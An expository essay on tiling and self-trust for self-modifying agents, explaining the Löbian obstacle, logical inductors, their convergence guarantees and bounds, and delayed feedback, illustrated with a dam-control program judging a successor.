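# Asymptotic and finite-time guarantees in self-trust and tiling results

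## The problem: judging a successor while still computing

An agent that can rewrite its own code, or build another agent to take over its work, has to judge its successor before it can work out what the successor will do. A small field between logic and decision theory studies when an agent is justified in trusting its successor. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, did much of the early work. The main positive results concern reasoners that are still unsure what their own computations will yield, and most of them describe what happens in the limit as the reasoner's running time grows without bound. An agent that has to decide on a particular day also needs some idea of how wrong its trust could be on that day.

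Suppose a program controls the gates of a dam and has an exact, deterministic model of the river, so a long enough computation could answer any question about the coming year. Tonight the program can keep control or hand it to a version of itself that computes a thousand times longer before each decision. The new version would probably manage the gates better, but the program does not have enough computing time before tonight to check this by simulating it. It has to judge the new version from what it knows about how that version works.

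The *predecessor* is the agent deciding now, and the *successor* is the agent whose conduct it has to judge. Often they are the same agent at two times. For example, a program that only keeps thinking has its later self as a successor. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, say that the predecessor trusts the successor if it would not prefer to modify the successor, given the opportunity and a stated set of possible modifications. A set of properties *tiles* if the earlier stages of an agent with those properties trust the later ones, so that the properties repeat through time as a tile repeats across a floor.

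A property rarely tiles by itself. Suppose the dam program never lets the water rise above a certain mark, and someone argues that it will keep this rule because it forecasts floods accurately and can predict what the rule prevents. That argument holds only if the accurate forecasting also survives every rewrite.

Trust would be easy to establish if the predecessor could list the successor's actions in advance. Demski and colleagues prove such a result in a few lines, for an agent that fixes its whole policy (one action for every observation it could ever make) in a single maximisation. That agent gains nothing by rewriting a policy it has already judged best, provided that rewriting itself carries no reward or penalty. They find the result unsatisfying because the agent has no second decision point to trust. They therefore adopt a requirement that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff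 called the Vingean principle in 2013. Under this principle, a tiling result should allow for a predecessor that cannot predict what the successor will do, and should base trust on more abstract knowledge of the successor's properties.

### Löb's theorem and the hope placed in probability

The first attempts relied on proof. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied agents that act only after proving that the action meets some criterion, and that may build successors of the same kind. Yudkowsky (2013) announced their draft in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* and gave a reason for wanting something like proof. An agent may rewrite itself many times, and statistical testing leaves a separate chance of catastrophe at each rewrite, while a proof from true axioms adds no such chance.

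Löb's theorem applies to any formal theory with enough arithmetic to express statements about its own proofs. If such a theory proves "if this theory proves S, then S is true", then it also proves S. A consistent theory therefore cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true, since it would then prove every statement, including false ones. Suppose the predecessor and the successor reason in the same theory, and the predecessor wants to prove that any action the successor proves safe will be safe. It does not know which action this will be, so it needs to infer truth from provability in general, which the theory cannot justify. This is the *Löbian obstacle*. The predecessor can still approve a successor that uses a weaker theory, but each successor in a chain would then have to use a weaker theory than the one before. In *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded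 Intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) examined naive approaches in one model based on formal logic. Some left the agent unable to justify even obviously safe rewrites, and others let it reason incorrectly and put off an important task forever.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle for agents that reason by proof, but left open how a self-modifying agent that reasons with probabilities should make decisions. Probability still looked promising because, as Demski and colleagues report, Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning.

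Let F be a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. A consistent theory cannot prove that it will never prove F, because that would be proving its own consistency. But a reasoner that assigns probabilities can know that it gives F less than 90%. It can refute F, so it can know that it gives not-F at least 90%, and that its probabilities for F and not-F add up to one. A conditional with a false first half is true, so the reasoner can establish "if I give F at least 90%, then F is true". If a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem held, the reasoner would have to accept F, which it has refuted.

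This removes an obstacle to trust but doesn't establish trust, and Armstrong did not offer a tiling result based on it. Demski and colleagues sketch some tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. In the most interesting one, the agent need not know which action its later self will choose, but it must estimate the value of that choice as well as if it knew the action, like a chess player who knows how good the next move will be before finding it. They think this requirement nearly violates the Vingean principle, and that a realistic theorem needs an account of agents that are uncertain about computations. They start from the framework of logical induction.

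### A market in sentences

Ordinary probability theory does not allow the dam program's kind of doubt. Suppose a long calculation ends in a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it ends in a 7. A statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfectly coherent reasoner must be as sure of the 7 as of 1 + 1 = 2 before doing any of the calculation. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) does not require the reasoner to be perfectly coherent on each day. It requires instead that nobody with limited computing power can make unlimited money by betting against the reasoner's beliefs.

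Each sentence φ of a formal language becomes a share, worth one dollar if φ is true and nothing if it is false. On day n the reasoner posts a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for every sentence, and stands ready to buy or sell at that price. A price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%. A *deductive process* settles sentences over time. Every day it issues a finite list of what it has established so far, and the list never shrinks. In the standard example, the list for day n holds every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. The prices are supposed to anticipate what the theory will prove or disprove, well before a mechanical search finds the proofs, a goal that Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) describe in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*.

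A *trader* is a strategy for betting against the prices. On day n, it must write down its order in time polynomial in n, that is, at most some fixed power of n. The order may depend on all prices up to and including that day's, but only continuously, so a tiny change in price can cause only a small change in the order. Self-reference makes this restriction necessary. A sentence can be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader could buy shares of that sentence at every price below 50 cents and sell them at every price from 50 cents up, the reasoner would have no safe price to post, because a share pays a dollar whenever the trader buys and nothing whenever it sells. A continuous trader that switches from buying to selling as the price rises must do neither at some price in between, and the reasoner can safely post that price.

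A trader *exploits* the market if it makes unbounded gains at bounded risk. Each day, the trader's holdings have a value under every assignment of truth and falsehood consistent with what the deductive process has settled so far. Formally, exploiting the market means that these values, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a market that prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day and a trader that buys one share every day. If the deductive process settles the sentence on day t, the trader never has more than 50t cents at risk, and each share it buys after day t brings a sure profit of 50 cents.

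A market satisfies the *logical induction criterion* if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Such a market is called a *logical inductor*, and Garrabrant and colleagues construct a computable one for every deductive process. Their algorithm simulates a growing pool of traders, limits each to a budget, and uses a fixed-point theorem to find daily prices at which the pool as a whole can gain almost nothing.

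The criterion allows finite gains of any size. A trader that wins a million dollars from the reasoner's early mistakes and nothing after that has not exploited the market. The reasoner's mistakes must eventually stop being profitable, but the criterion does not limit how long that takes.

### Sequences, expectations and later days

Most theorems about logical inductors concern infinite sequences of sentences rather than single sentences, because traders make money from patterns. A sequence is *efficiently computable* if a machine can write down its nth sentence in time polynomial in n, however hard that sentence is to settle. Suppose a subroutine of the dam program returns 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but no general proof of this exists and the running time grows very quickly with n. The sentence "on input n, the subroutine returns 0, 1 or 2" is still easy to write down. Garrabrant and colleagues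 prove that the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to one dollar as n grows, even though the deductive process may not confirm that sentence until much later.

The following argument is typical of the whole theory. Imagine a trader that waits until the nth sentence costs less than 90 cents on day n, buys one share, waits for the deductive process to settle that sentence, collects a dollar, and starts again. It never risks more than a dollar. If the price were below 90 cents on infinitely many days, the trader's profits would grow without bound, which the criterion rules out, so there can be only finitely many such days. The argument does not show how many there are or when the last one occurs.

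Looking at the nth sentence on day n is a convention. If a machine can list a sequence efficiently, it can also list the even-numbered and odd-numbered sentences separately. Taking the nth sentence from each list on day n covers two sentences of the original sequence a day, so the inductor eventually learns the pattern at that rate. By the same reasoning, it can eventually cover n² sentences by day n. The date at which learning sets in is still unknown.

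The dam program cares about more than true and false. Let X be the share of the coming year in which the water stays within its safe range if the successor works the gates. In the exact model X is a definite number between 0 and 1, although the program does not yet know it. Garrabrant and colleagues define the reasoner's expectation of such a quantity on day n as the average of n prices:

Eₙ(X) = (1/n) · [Pₙ(X > 0) + Pₙ(X > 1/n) + … + Pₙ(X > (n−1)/n)]

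If the four prices on day 4 are 100, 80, 50 and 10 cents, the expectation is 0.6. The number of slices increases by one each day.

A logical inductor is itself a computation, so today it can have an expectation of its own future prices. A *deferral function* f gives the later day f(n) for each day n. It must satisfy f(n) > n, and a machine must be able to compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n). The functions n + 1, 2ⁿ and 1000n all qualify, and 1000n fits the dam program's slower successor. The second condition ensures that a reasoner with the computing time available on day f(n) can work out that this is the day in question. A function that returned n + 1 or n + 2 depending on the answer to a problem needing 2ⁿ steps would fail this condition. The self-trust theorems state, roughly, that today's expectation of X agrees with today's expectation of what the reasoner will expect X to be on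 day f(n).

### What the different guarantees promise

"Agrees" has a weak meaning here. For sequences of numbers, xₙ ≈ yₙ means that xₙ − yₙ tends to zero, so for every tolerance there is a day N after which they always differ by less than that tolerance. Garrabrant and colleagues set no limit on how large N can become as the tolerance shrinks, and they warn that convergence may take a very long time.

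An error that equals 1 on every day up to day 10¹⁰⁰ and 0 afterwards satisfies the definition. So does an error of 1/ln(ln n) on day n, which doesn't drop below a tenth until the day number has more than 9,500 digits. A guarantee that the dam program's error ≈ 0 therefore doesn't, by itself, limit the size of the error tonight.

Other theorems in this area give guarantees that are stronger than ≈, weaker than it, or hard to compare with it. In the table, eₙ is the size of the error on day n.

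| Guarantee | Condition on the error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In the limit | eₙ → 0 | A logical inductor's day-n price for the nth theorem in an efficiently computable sequence tends to one dollar. |
| On average | (e₁ + … + eₙ)/n → 0 | A forecaster errs badly on days 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and never on other days. |
| Mistake bound | eₙ exceeds a given size on at most M days | A forecaster follows the majority of 1,024 advisers and drops each adviser who errs. If one adviser never errs, the forecaster makes at most 10 mistakes. |
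| Explicit rate | eₙ ≤ r(n) for a known function r | If the prices on day n already obeyed the laws of probability, cutting the range of X into n slices would shift its expectation by at most 1/n. |
| Exact at a stated time | no error term | No proof of a contradiction from Peano arithmetic has a million symbols or fewer. |

An explicit rate that falls to zero implies a guarantee in the limit, and if errors are bounded, a guarantee in the limit implies one on average. Neither implication holds in reverse. For example, the forecaster in the second row has seven bad days in the first million, so its average error over that period is at most 0.000007, but bad days never stop occurring. This record would satisfy an insurer who covers a million separate handovers, but the owner of one dam hands over only once and could do so on a bad day, such as day 1,000.

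Averages can also hide errors that cancel. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a theorem of this type about the average signed gap between a logical inductor's prices and the sentences' truth values. If half the sentences are true, a reasoner that prices every sentence at 50 cents has an average gap of zero but is off by 50 cents every time. The theorem also assumes that a polynomial-time machine can determine the truth values of the earlier sentences in the sample before the next one is due. Without such feedback, they show only that the average gap keeps returning close to zero, possibly after long periods away from it. If a successor's choices take a year to show their effects, the feedback may well come too late.

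A mistake bound limits how many errors a forecaster makes, but not when it makes them. The forecaster with 1,024 advisers may make its ten mistakes in the first fortnight or spread them over a century, so tonight's forecast could be one of them. Once someone has seen it make ten mistakes, they know it will make no more. A guarantee in the limit also implies that errors above any given size are finite in number, but it doesn't give that number, so nobody can tell when the last one has happened.

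Only an explicit rate or an exact statement counts as a *finite-time guarantee*, which gives a predecessor a definite bound on a definite day. Even when a statement is exact, the guarantee about a reasoner's belief in it can be less precise. For example, whether Peano arithmetic yields a contradiction within a million symbols is a yes-or-no question about finitely many strings. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor over a consistent theory comes to believe that the theory yields no contradiction within a given number of symbols, even if that number grows as fast as any computable function of n. However, its confidence in these statements on day n is again only ≈ 1.

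## Convergence rates: what is impossible and what one algorithm guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues concede that logical inductors have "abysmal runtime and uncomputable convergence bounds", and they prove that no program can compute, for every sentence, the day N after which an inductor's errors stay below a given size. If the dam program could compute N, it could check tonight whether that day had passed, and so could use a guarantee that is otherwise only about the limit. Their algorithm still satisfies an explicit inequality on every day, which limits how much each trader can ever win from it.

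### No computable deadline covers every sentence

A logical inductor's price for a fixed sentence φ converges. If the price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. Garrabrant and colleagues write P∞(φ) for the limit and show that the limits are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability and equal 1 for every theorem and 0 for every sentence the theory refutes.

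Suppose a program r could take any sentence φ and any tolerance ε and return a day after which the price of φ stays within ε of its limit. Anyone could then compute P∞(φ) to any precision by running the inductor past that day and reading off the price. Being able to compute P∞ this way leads to a contradiction.

Put all the sentences of arithmetic in a list and start with an empty collection. Let C be the conjunction of everything collected so far, and take the next sentence φ from the list. Coherence gives

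P∞(C and φ) + P∞(C and not-φ) = P∞(C)

The right-hand side is positive (it is 1 at the start), so at least one term on the left is positive. The procedure computes both terms more and more precisely until one is certainly above zero, adds φ or not-φ to the collection accordingly, and moves to the next sentence. Each step finishes, because a close enough approximation to a positive number excludes zero. The procedure never adds a sentence that contradicts Peano arithmetic together with the earlier choices, because the conjunction of that sentence with those choices would have a limiting probability of zero. The finished collection would be a consistent theory that contains Peano arithmetic and decides every arithmetical sentence, and a program could list its sentences one by one. Gödel's incompleteness theorem, in Rosser's form, rules out such a theory, so r cannot exist.

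One participant in *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, gives a shorter argument. With a computable rate, one could eventually show for each sentence either that its limit is not 0 or that its limit is not 1. Sorting the sentences this way would give a computable set that contains every provable sentence and no disprovable one, but logicians have proved that no such set exists.

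The proof that Garrabrant and colleagues give starts from a weaker assumption. Suppose a program f supplies a deadline for provable sentences only. If the theory proves φ, then the price of φ stays above 1 − ε after day f(φ, ε), and for unprovable sentences f may return any day. For any φ, we can then run two searches in parallel, one for a proof of φ and one for a missed deadline, meaning a whole number b and a day n later than f(φ, 1/b) on which the price of φ is at most 1 − 1/b. If φ has a proof, the first search finds it, and no deadline is ever missed. If φ has no proof, its limiting price is strictly below 1, because a logical inductor's prices converge to 1 only for sentences that its theory proves. For a large enough b, the price then stays below 1 − 1/b from some day on, so the second search succeeds. Either way the procedure stops, and the search that succeeded determines whether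 φ is provable. No program can do this for every sentence in the language of Peano arithmetic, so f is not computable.

Both arguments concern a single program that handles all sentences. For any one sentence and tolerance, some day N is late enough, and a trivial program prints that N, but there is no general method for finding it. The arguments also fail for classes of sentences whose provability a program can decide. The dam program's questions about the coming year form such a class, because a long enough run of the river model answers each of them, so the arguments don't rule out a computable deadline for those questions. However, the obvious deadline is the day the run finishes, and the program has to choose long before that.

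The logical induction criterion alone cannot supply an earlier deadline, because changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor. A bound for a specific day has to come from a particular algorithm. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between how long an inductor spends computing its prices for day n and how fast those prices approach their limits, but they leave it to others to quantify. The running time of their own algorithm depends on the order in which it lists traders and fractions, which their definitions don't fix. The algorithm also has no way to concentrate on one question, so a program built on it could not prioritize the question of tonight's handover over the rest of arithmetic.

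A later post, *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, establishes an exact tradeoff between computing time and days. An ordinary logical inductor only has to withstand polynomial-time traders. If its prices are read only on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, with the nth reading on day 2^(2ⁿ), the sequence of readings is a logical inductor that withstands exponential-time traders, relative to what the deductive process has settled by those days. This stronger guarantee requires discarding the prices from all the days in between, and it too holds only in the limit.

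### How the algorithm sets its prices

The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues has three parts, called MarketMaker, Budgeter and TradingFirm.

MarketMaker sets prices against a single trader. On day n it receives the trader's order as a function from prices to the number of shares of each sentence the trader would buy or sell. It then looks for prices at which the order cannot earn anything. We can picture an adjustment that raises each price by the number of shares the trader would buy, or lowers it by the number it would sell, while keeping it between 0 and 1. If the trader buys 0.8 − p shares at price p, and sells when that number is negative, the adjustment moves any starting price straight to 0.8, where the trader neither buys nor sells. If the trader buys one share at any price, the adjustment moves the price to 1, where a share cannot bring a profit.

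The trader's orders vary continuously with prices, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the adjustment leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only sentences priced at one dollar and sells only sentences priced at zero, so it cannot gain however the sentences turn out. The exact prices may be irrational numbers, which a program cannot write down in full. MarketMaker therefore tries lists of fractions until it finds prices at which day n's order gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars under every assignment of truth values. Since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … never exceeds 1, the trader's total gain always stays below one dollar.

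The algorithm has to withstand infinitely many traders, which it does by pooling them into one. The pool has to limit each trader's losses, because otherwise one trader could win without limit while another lost just as much, keeping the pool's total below a dollar. Budgeter enforces this limit by taking a trader and a budget of b dollars, and scaling down any order that could push the trader's total loss past b under some assignment consistent with what the deductive process has settled so far. If the trader's original orders would already have used up the budget, Budgeter cancels all its later orders. A trader whose possible losses never reach b is left unchanged.

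To assemble the pool, TradingFirm lists every efficiently computable trader by pairing each possible program with each possible polynomial time limit. If a program fails to produce a valid order in time, it counts as an empty order. Trader k joins on day k. For every trader k and every whole-dollar budget b, the pool contains a copy of trader k with budget b, whose orders TradingFirm multiplies by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. These weights add up to one. The pooled order is a sum of infinitely many terms, but computing it takes only finite work each day, because only n traders have joined by day n and very large budgets don't constrain any of them. Each day TradingFirm outputs the pooled order, and MarketMaker finds prices at which that order gains almost nothing.

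### A ceiling on each trader's winnings

Two facts about this construction combine into a bound that holds on every day. The pool as a whole gains less than one dollar. And a copy with budget b can lose at most b dollars, which counts for b · 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ dollars in the pool. Adding this up over all traders and budgets gives 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + … = 2, so all the other copies together lose at most two dollars, whichever copy one singles out. If trader k with budget b has gained G dollars since it joined, then

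2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ · G − 2 < 1, and therefore G < 3 · 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ

The inequality holds on every day, not only in the limit, and under every assignment of truth values that the deductive process has not yet excluded. Garrabrant and colleagues use the two-dollar estimate only to show that no trader's winnings are unlimited, which is all that their criterion requires. A participant in *some criticisms of the logical induction paper* points out that their proofs also contain a mistake bound if one tracks each trader's starting wealth. In the pool, the weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ corresponds to that starting wealth.

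Consider again the trader that buys theorems for 90 cents or less and holds one at a time until the deductive process settles it. It never risks a full dollar, so a budget of b = 1 leaves it unchanged. Suppose it is number 20 on the list. Its winnings stay below 3 · 2²¹ dollars, or $6,291,456, and each completed bet earns at least 10 cents. It therefore completes fewer than 62,914,560 bets, so the inductor makes at most about 63 million settled errors of this kind. (The trader's order must be continuous in the price, so it tapers off just above 90 cents. Strictly speaking, the bound therefore counts shares bought at 90 cents or less.) The trader also appears unchanged in the copies with larger budgets, and counting those copies too would halve the bound.

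The guarantee depends on the trader's place in the list. If the same trader comes first, the ceiling is 12 dollars, and the inductor makes fewer than 120 settled errors. But if TradingFirm lists programs in order of length, a 100-bit program comes somewhere around position 2¹⁰⁰. Its ceiling is then about 3 · 2^(2¹⁰⁰) dollars, a number with too many digits to write out. The program also joins only around day 2¹⁰⁰ and has no influence on prices until then.

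One participant in the *some criticisms of the logical induction paper* discussion proposes a partial remedy, which is to weight each trader by 2 to the power of minus its program's length, since people expect simple patterns to matter more than complicated ones. If those weights still add up to no more than one, the ceiling for the 100-bit trader with b = 1 falls to 3 · 2¹⁰¹ dollars, or roughly 7.6 · 10³⁰, which is still too large to reassure the owner of a dam. The same participant mentions choosing the traders and their order to suit a particular field. Someone building an inductor to judge successors could put the traders that detect misplaced trust first, which would lower their ceilings to a few dollars. All these figures are upper limits, and the inductor's actual losses may be much smaller.

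There is no single day after which no trader can increase its money by more than, say, one per cent, as another participant in *some criticisms of the logical induction paper* explains. If exactly one of a thousand sentences is true and nothing favours any of them, a sensible reasoner prices each at a tenth of a cent. Some trader has the true sentence written into its program, buys it, and multiplies its money by a thousand when the deductive process settles the matter. However late the day, the reasoner will still have questions like this to answer and some trader will already have the answer, so the most one can ask for is a separate ceiling for each trader.

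The example also affects how to interpret the ceiling. The lucky trader's profit is not evidence of a fault in the prices, because no reasoner with the same information could have done better. But the winnings of a trader that applies a simple rule, such as buying cheap theorems, do measure errors that the reasoner could have learned to avoid.

### Why a count gives no date

The ceiling limits completed bets, and a bet is complete only when the trader can collect its profit. Suppose the deductive process settles the nth sentence on day 2ⁿ. The trader buys the first sentence on day 1 and collects on day 2, buys the second on day 2 and collects on day 4, then buys the fourth on day 4 and collects on day 16. If theorems remain underpriced throughout, it buys on days 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and its sixth purchase comes on a day whose number has 19,729 digits. Between days 16 and 65,536, it skips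 65,519 underpriced theorems.

The following table shows how the delay affects the first trader in the list, whose ceiling is just under 120 bets. It assumes that the prices are wrong every day.

| A bet made on day n closes on day | The trader bets on days | Its 120th bet closes on day |
|---|---|---|
| n + 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, … | 121 |
| 1000n | 1, 1,000, 1,000,000, 10⁹, 10¹², … | 10³⁶⁰ |
| 2ⁿ | 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536, … | a tower of 120 twos, 2^(2^(2^…)) |

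The 120th bet can never close, because its profit would push the total above the ceiling. So at least one price up to the date in the last column must be right or nearly right. This finite-time guarantee is weak. Even in the top row, where the wait is a single day, the errors need not shrink in the first 121 days.

Garrabrant and colleagues remark that they chose their traders to keep the proofs easy, and that cleverer ones would exploit bad prices faster. An obvious improvement is to hold many bets at once, but the budget soon limits this. They give the example of a trader that, on each day n, spends a dollar on something it can sell for two dollars on day 4n. By day 100 it has spent $100 and collected $50 from the 25 bets that have closed. By day 10,000 it is $5,000 down. Budgeter would shut it down because its debts grow without limit, even though all its bets will win.

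Their own repair is a trader that keeps a record of its open bets and limits each new bet to the money still free. Between day 16 and day 65,536, such a trader could put a tiny fraction of its dollar on every theorem, instead of the whole dollar on one, and so respond to errors on all of those days. But it would still earn only about ten cents on the dollar, because it gets its money back only when the deductive process catches up. Spreading the money changes which errors the ceiling covers, but not the pace of learning.

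If the price of a sentence rises before the deductive process decides it, a trader that holds a share can sell it and keep the difference. The purchase and the sale cancel out, so the trader's profit no longer depends on whether the sentence is true. A bet is therefore settled when the trader's exposure ends, which can happen through either a proof or a change in the inductor's prices.

Bets on the inductor's own later beliefs close in this way. Suppose that on day n the dam program expects X, the share of the coming year with the water in its safe range, to be 0.6, but also expects that on day f(n) its expectation of X will be 0.7. A trader can buy a bundle of shares for 60 cents that pays about X dollars, and sell another for 70 cents that pays the program's expectation of X on day f(n). This leaves the trader with 10 cents. On day f(n), the program's expectation of X is one of that day's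 prices. If the program's beliefs about its own current prices are accurate, both bundles now cost the same, so the trader can sell the first, buy back the second and keep the 10 cents. The trader doesn't have to wait until X is known, or until the deductive process finds a formal proof of the program's price on day f(n), which may take much longer.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove the self-trust theorem in the same way. They show that the two expectations agree on day f(n), then carry the agreement back to day n. But their result that an inductor knows its own current prices is guaranteed only in the limit. On an early day f(n), the two bundles may still differ in price, and the trader may lose its 10 cents when it closes the bet. So the error in the program's trust tonight depends partly on a later error in its self-knowledge, and the size of that error is also unknown.

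The delay in these bets is how far ahead the successor is, so a more distant successor leaves traders fewer chances to correct the program's self-trust. If the successor is the program one day later, bets close the next day and traders can correct its self-trust continually (top row of the table). For the successor that computes a thousand times longer, f(n) = 1000n (middle row), and a trader that puts all its money in one bet at a time completes only three bets in the first billion days.

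### Learning from late feedback

Three of the same researchers had already studied late settlement in a simpler setting, without logic. In *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) consider a learner that predicts a sequence of random outcomes using a list of forecasters, and that may have to wait longer and longer to see each outcome. The usual measure of success in such problems is *regret*, the learner's total loss minus that of the best forecaster on the list. A learner normally counts as good if its average regret per prediction tends to zero.

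When delays grow, even a perfect learner can fail this test. In their example, forecasters predict one fair coin toss once, a second toss ten times, a third a hundred times, and so on. They learn the result of each toss only after making all their predictions about it. The best possible prediction is always 50%, which loses a quarter of a point each time under the usual squared-error score. A forecaster who always predicts heads with certainty loses nothing when the coin lands heads and a full point per prediction when it lands tails.

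If the fourth coin lands heads, the perfect forecaster has lost 277.75 points after 1,111 predictions. The gambler has lost at most 111, even if the first three coins all landed tails, and so leads by at least 15% of the 1,111 points that could be lost. If the fourth coin lands tails, a gambler who always predicts tails leads by at least as much. The newest coin always accounts for nine tenths of all predictions, so one lucky toss outweighs any earlier losses. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor show that no learner can bring its average regret to zero when both gamblers are on the list. Giving less weight to later predictions would fix this example, but the problem returns if the number of predictions about each coin grows fast enough.

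Sentences can behave like these coins. Garrabrant and colleagues describe clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more sentences, where all the sentences in a cluster are true if a certain very late digit of π is even, and false otherwise. A reasoner that cannot predict such digits is right to give every sentence a probability of 50%, but its record will look terrible after almost every cluster. A successor's decisions may also form clusters. If many of them depend on one hidden feature of its code, they will turn out well or badly together, and a predecessor that counts each one as a separate test will greatly overestimate how much evidence it has.

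Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor propose an algorithm, EvOp, that resembles the trader that waits. It compares forecasters two at a time, and scores a prediction only if the two clearly disagreed and made it after learning the outcome of the last scored prediction. A gambler then gets one chance per coin instead of a thousand. EvOp copies whichever forecaster does best in its worst comparison. If some forecaster on the list gives the best possible predictions on part of the sequence, EvOp's loss on that part converges to that forecaster's loss.

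Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor do prove a deadline for EvOp. The result requires a finite list of forecasters that always make a prediction, one of them optimal. It also requires a known function g that limits how late the feedback on each prediction can be, and a known function h that limits how long any other forecaster can go without disagreeing with the optimal one. The calculation starts from day 1 and applies g and then h in each round. For any chosen probability below 1, enough rounds give a day from which, with that probability, EvOp always copies the optimal forecaster. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the permitted chance of failure, so each tenfold reduction in that chance requires a fixed number of additional rounds. If feedback on the nth prediction arrives on day 2ⁿ, however, each round adds another level of exponentiation, and the deadline has the same tower-like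 form as the bottom row of the table. They write that to call such bounds weak "is an understatement".

The deadline doesn't conflict with the impossibility proof, because it assumes the function g is given. If the outcomes are the outputs of arbitrary programs, some programs never stop and no such g exists. The theorem also requires an optimal forecaster on the list, and gives no guarantee if the best one is merely good. It applies to random outcomes, whereas a successor's decisions are the results of definite computations. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor expected the method to carry over to computations, but at the time they had no satisfactory definition of a computed sequence that looks random to polynomial-time forecasters.

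Later research on learning with delays has produced more practical methods, whose guarantees depend on how much feedback is still missing. *Multi-Agent Online Optimization with Delays* (2020) includes the case of a single learner that improves its guesses in small steps, with no upper limit on the delays. The learner can track which feedback is missing, so it can adjust its step size as it goes. To choose a safe step size, it adds up the feedback it has received and counts each missing item at its largest possible value. This works well if few items are missing. When the nth answer arrives on day 2ⁿ, the learner has 16 answers by day 65,536 and 65,520 are still missing, so its estimate consists almost entirely of worst-case values.

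## Does a guarantee in the limit give a reason to trust now?

The dam program has to decide about tonight's handover long before any useful deadline has passed. It still has the self-trust theorem, so it knows that its error tends to zero. A sceptic can argue that this knowledge is worth nothing tonight:

1. For any tolerance, there is a day N after which the program's error stays within that tolerance.
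2. The program does not know N, and no general method computes it.
3. The program has to decide on a fixed day n, which is tonight.
4. So the guarantee gives the program no reason to think that tonight's error is within the tolerance.

Premise 1 is the theorem itself, and premise 3 is an assumption of the example. Premise 2 has exceptions, but the only obvious deadline for the dam program's questions comes too late to help. The argument's weak point is the step from the premises to the conclusion, because even with N unknown, a guarantee might rule out some ways tonight's prices could be wrong.

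A guarantee in the limit that holds for every logical inductor doesn't rule out any prices over the first n days, however foolish, because changing the prices on finitely many days doesn't violate the logical induction criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of setting every price to zero on day 23. A particular algorithm can have stronger guarantees, such as a bound on each trader's winnings, but that bound is very loose.

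A program that assigns probabilities to the possible values of N gets slightly more from the guarantee. Because N is finite, the probability that day n is late enough approaches 1 as n grows. Tonight's probability could still be 99% or one in a billion, depending on how fast the program expects to learn, and the theorem does not determine which.

### The short-run objection to induction

Philosophers discussed this difficulty long before anyone studied self-modifying programs. *The short run* (Salmon, 1955) traces it to Charles Peirce, who held that probability belongs to inferences that people can repeat indefinitely. Peirce imagined someone who must draw a single card from one of two packs. One pack has 25 red cards and one black card, and the other has 25 black cards and one red card. A red card brings eternal happiness and a black card everlasting misery. Choosing the mostly black pack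 would be folly, but the frequency of red cards over many draws doesn't explain why, because the person draws only once. Salmon argues that without an explanation, nobody can say why probabilities should guide practical decisions.

Hans Reichenbach tried to justify induction by its behaviour in the long run. His rule is to expect the frequency observed so far to continue. In *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, he accepts David Hume's point that nobody can prove the rule will succeed, and compares our position to that of a sick man whose doctor can't promise that an operation will save him but knows that nothing else could. The rule will eventually find the limit of the frequency if there is one, and no rule could find a limit that doesn't exist.

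Reichenbach's rule can give badly wrong results early on, and it isn't the only rule that converges to the true frequency, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* explains. Suppose a rival rule predicts one minus the observed frequency for the first million observations and the observed frequency afterwards. If the water stayed in its safe range on 990 of the first 1,000 nights, Reichenbach's rule gives 99% for the future and the rival gives 1%, yet both converge to the true frequency. Reichenbach preferred his own rule as simpler and less risky, but convergence alone doesn't support that preference. Rudolf Carnap objected more generally in 1945 that a requirement on the long run is unhelpful because we care about how to reason in the short run, as Lin reports in *Convergence to the Truth*.

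Reichenbach conceded that a series that settles too late for anyone to observe is no better, for human purposes, than one that never settles, but he replied that his argument also works for series that settle soon enough for people to observe. This is correct for his rule, because if the observed frequency stays within one percentage point of some value from the 500th night on, so does the estimate. Logical inductors have no comparable property. Even when every sentence in a sequence is a theorem, which is as regular as a pattern can be, an inductor may still assign them all a probability of 50% for a million days.

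### Convergence as a minimum standard

Hanti Lin, a philosopher of science, argues that convergence can instead be used to rule out methods. In Lin's main example, an inquirer looks at ravens one by one and asks whether all ravens are black, assuming that any non-black raven would eventually turn up. After each raven, a method answers yes or no, or suspends judgment.

The best guarantee would be *uniform convergence*, meaning that some fixed number of observations is enough in every possible world. No method achieves this for the question of whether all ravens are black. After n black ravens, answering yes is wrong if the next raven is white, and any other response is wrong if all ravens are black. *Pointwise convergence* lets the number of observations differ from world to world. Ordinary induction, which answers yes until a non-black raven appears, converges pointwise. But a method that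 answers no after the third and fifth black ravens and otherwise behaves normally also converges pointwise, so Carnap's objection still applies.

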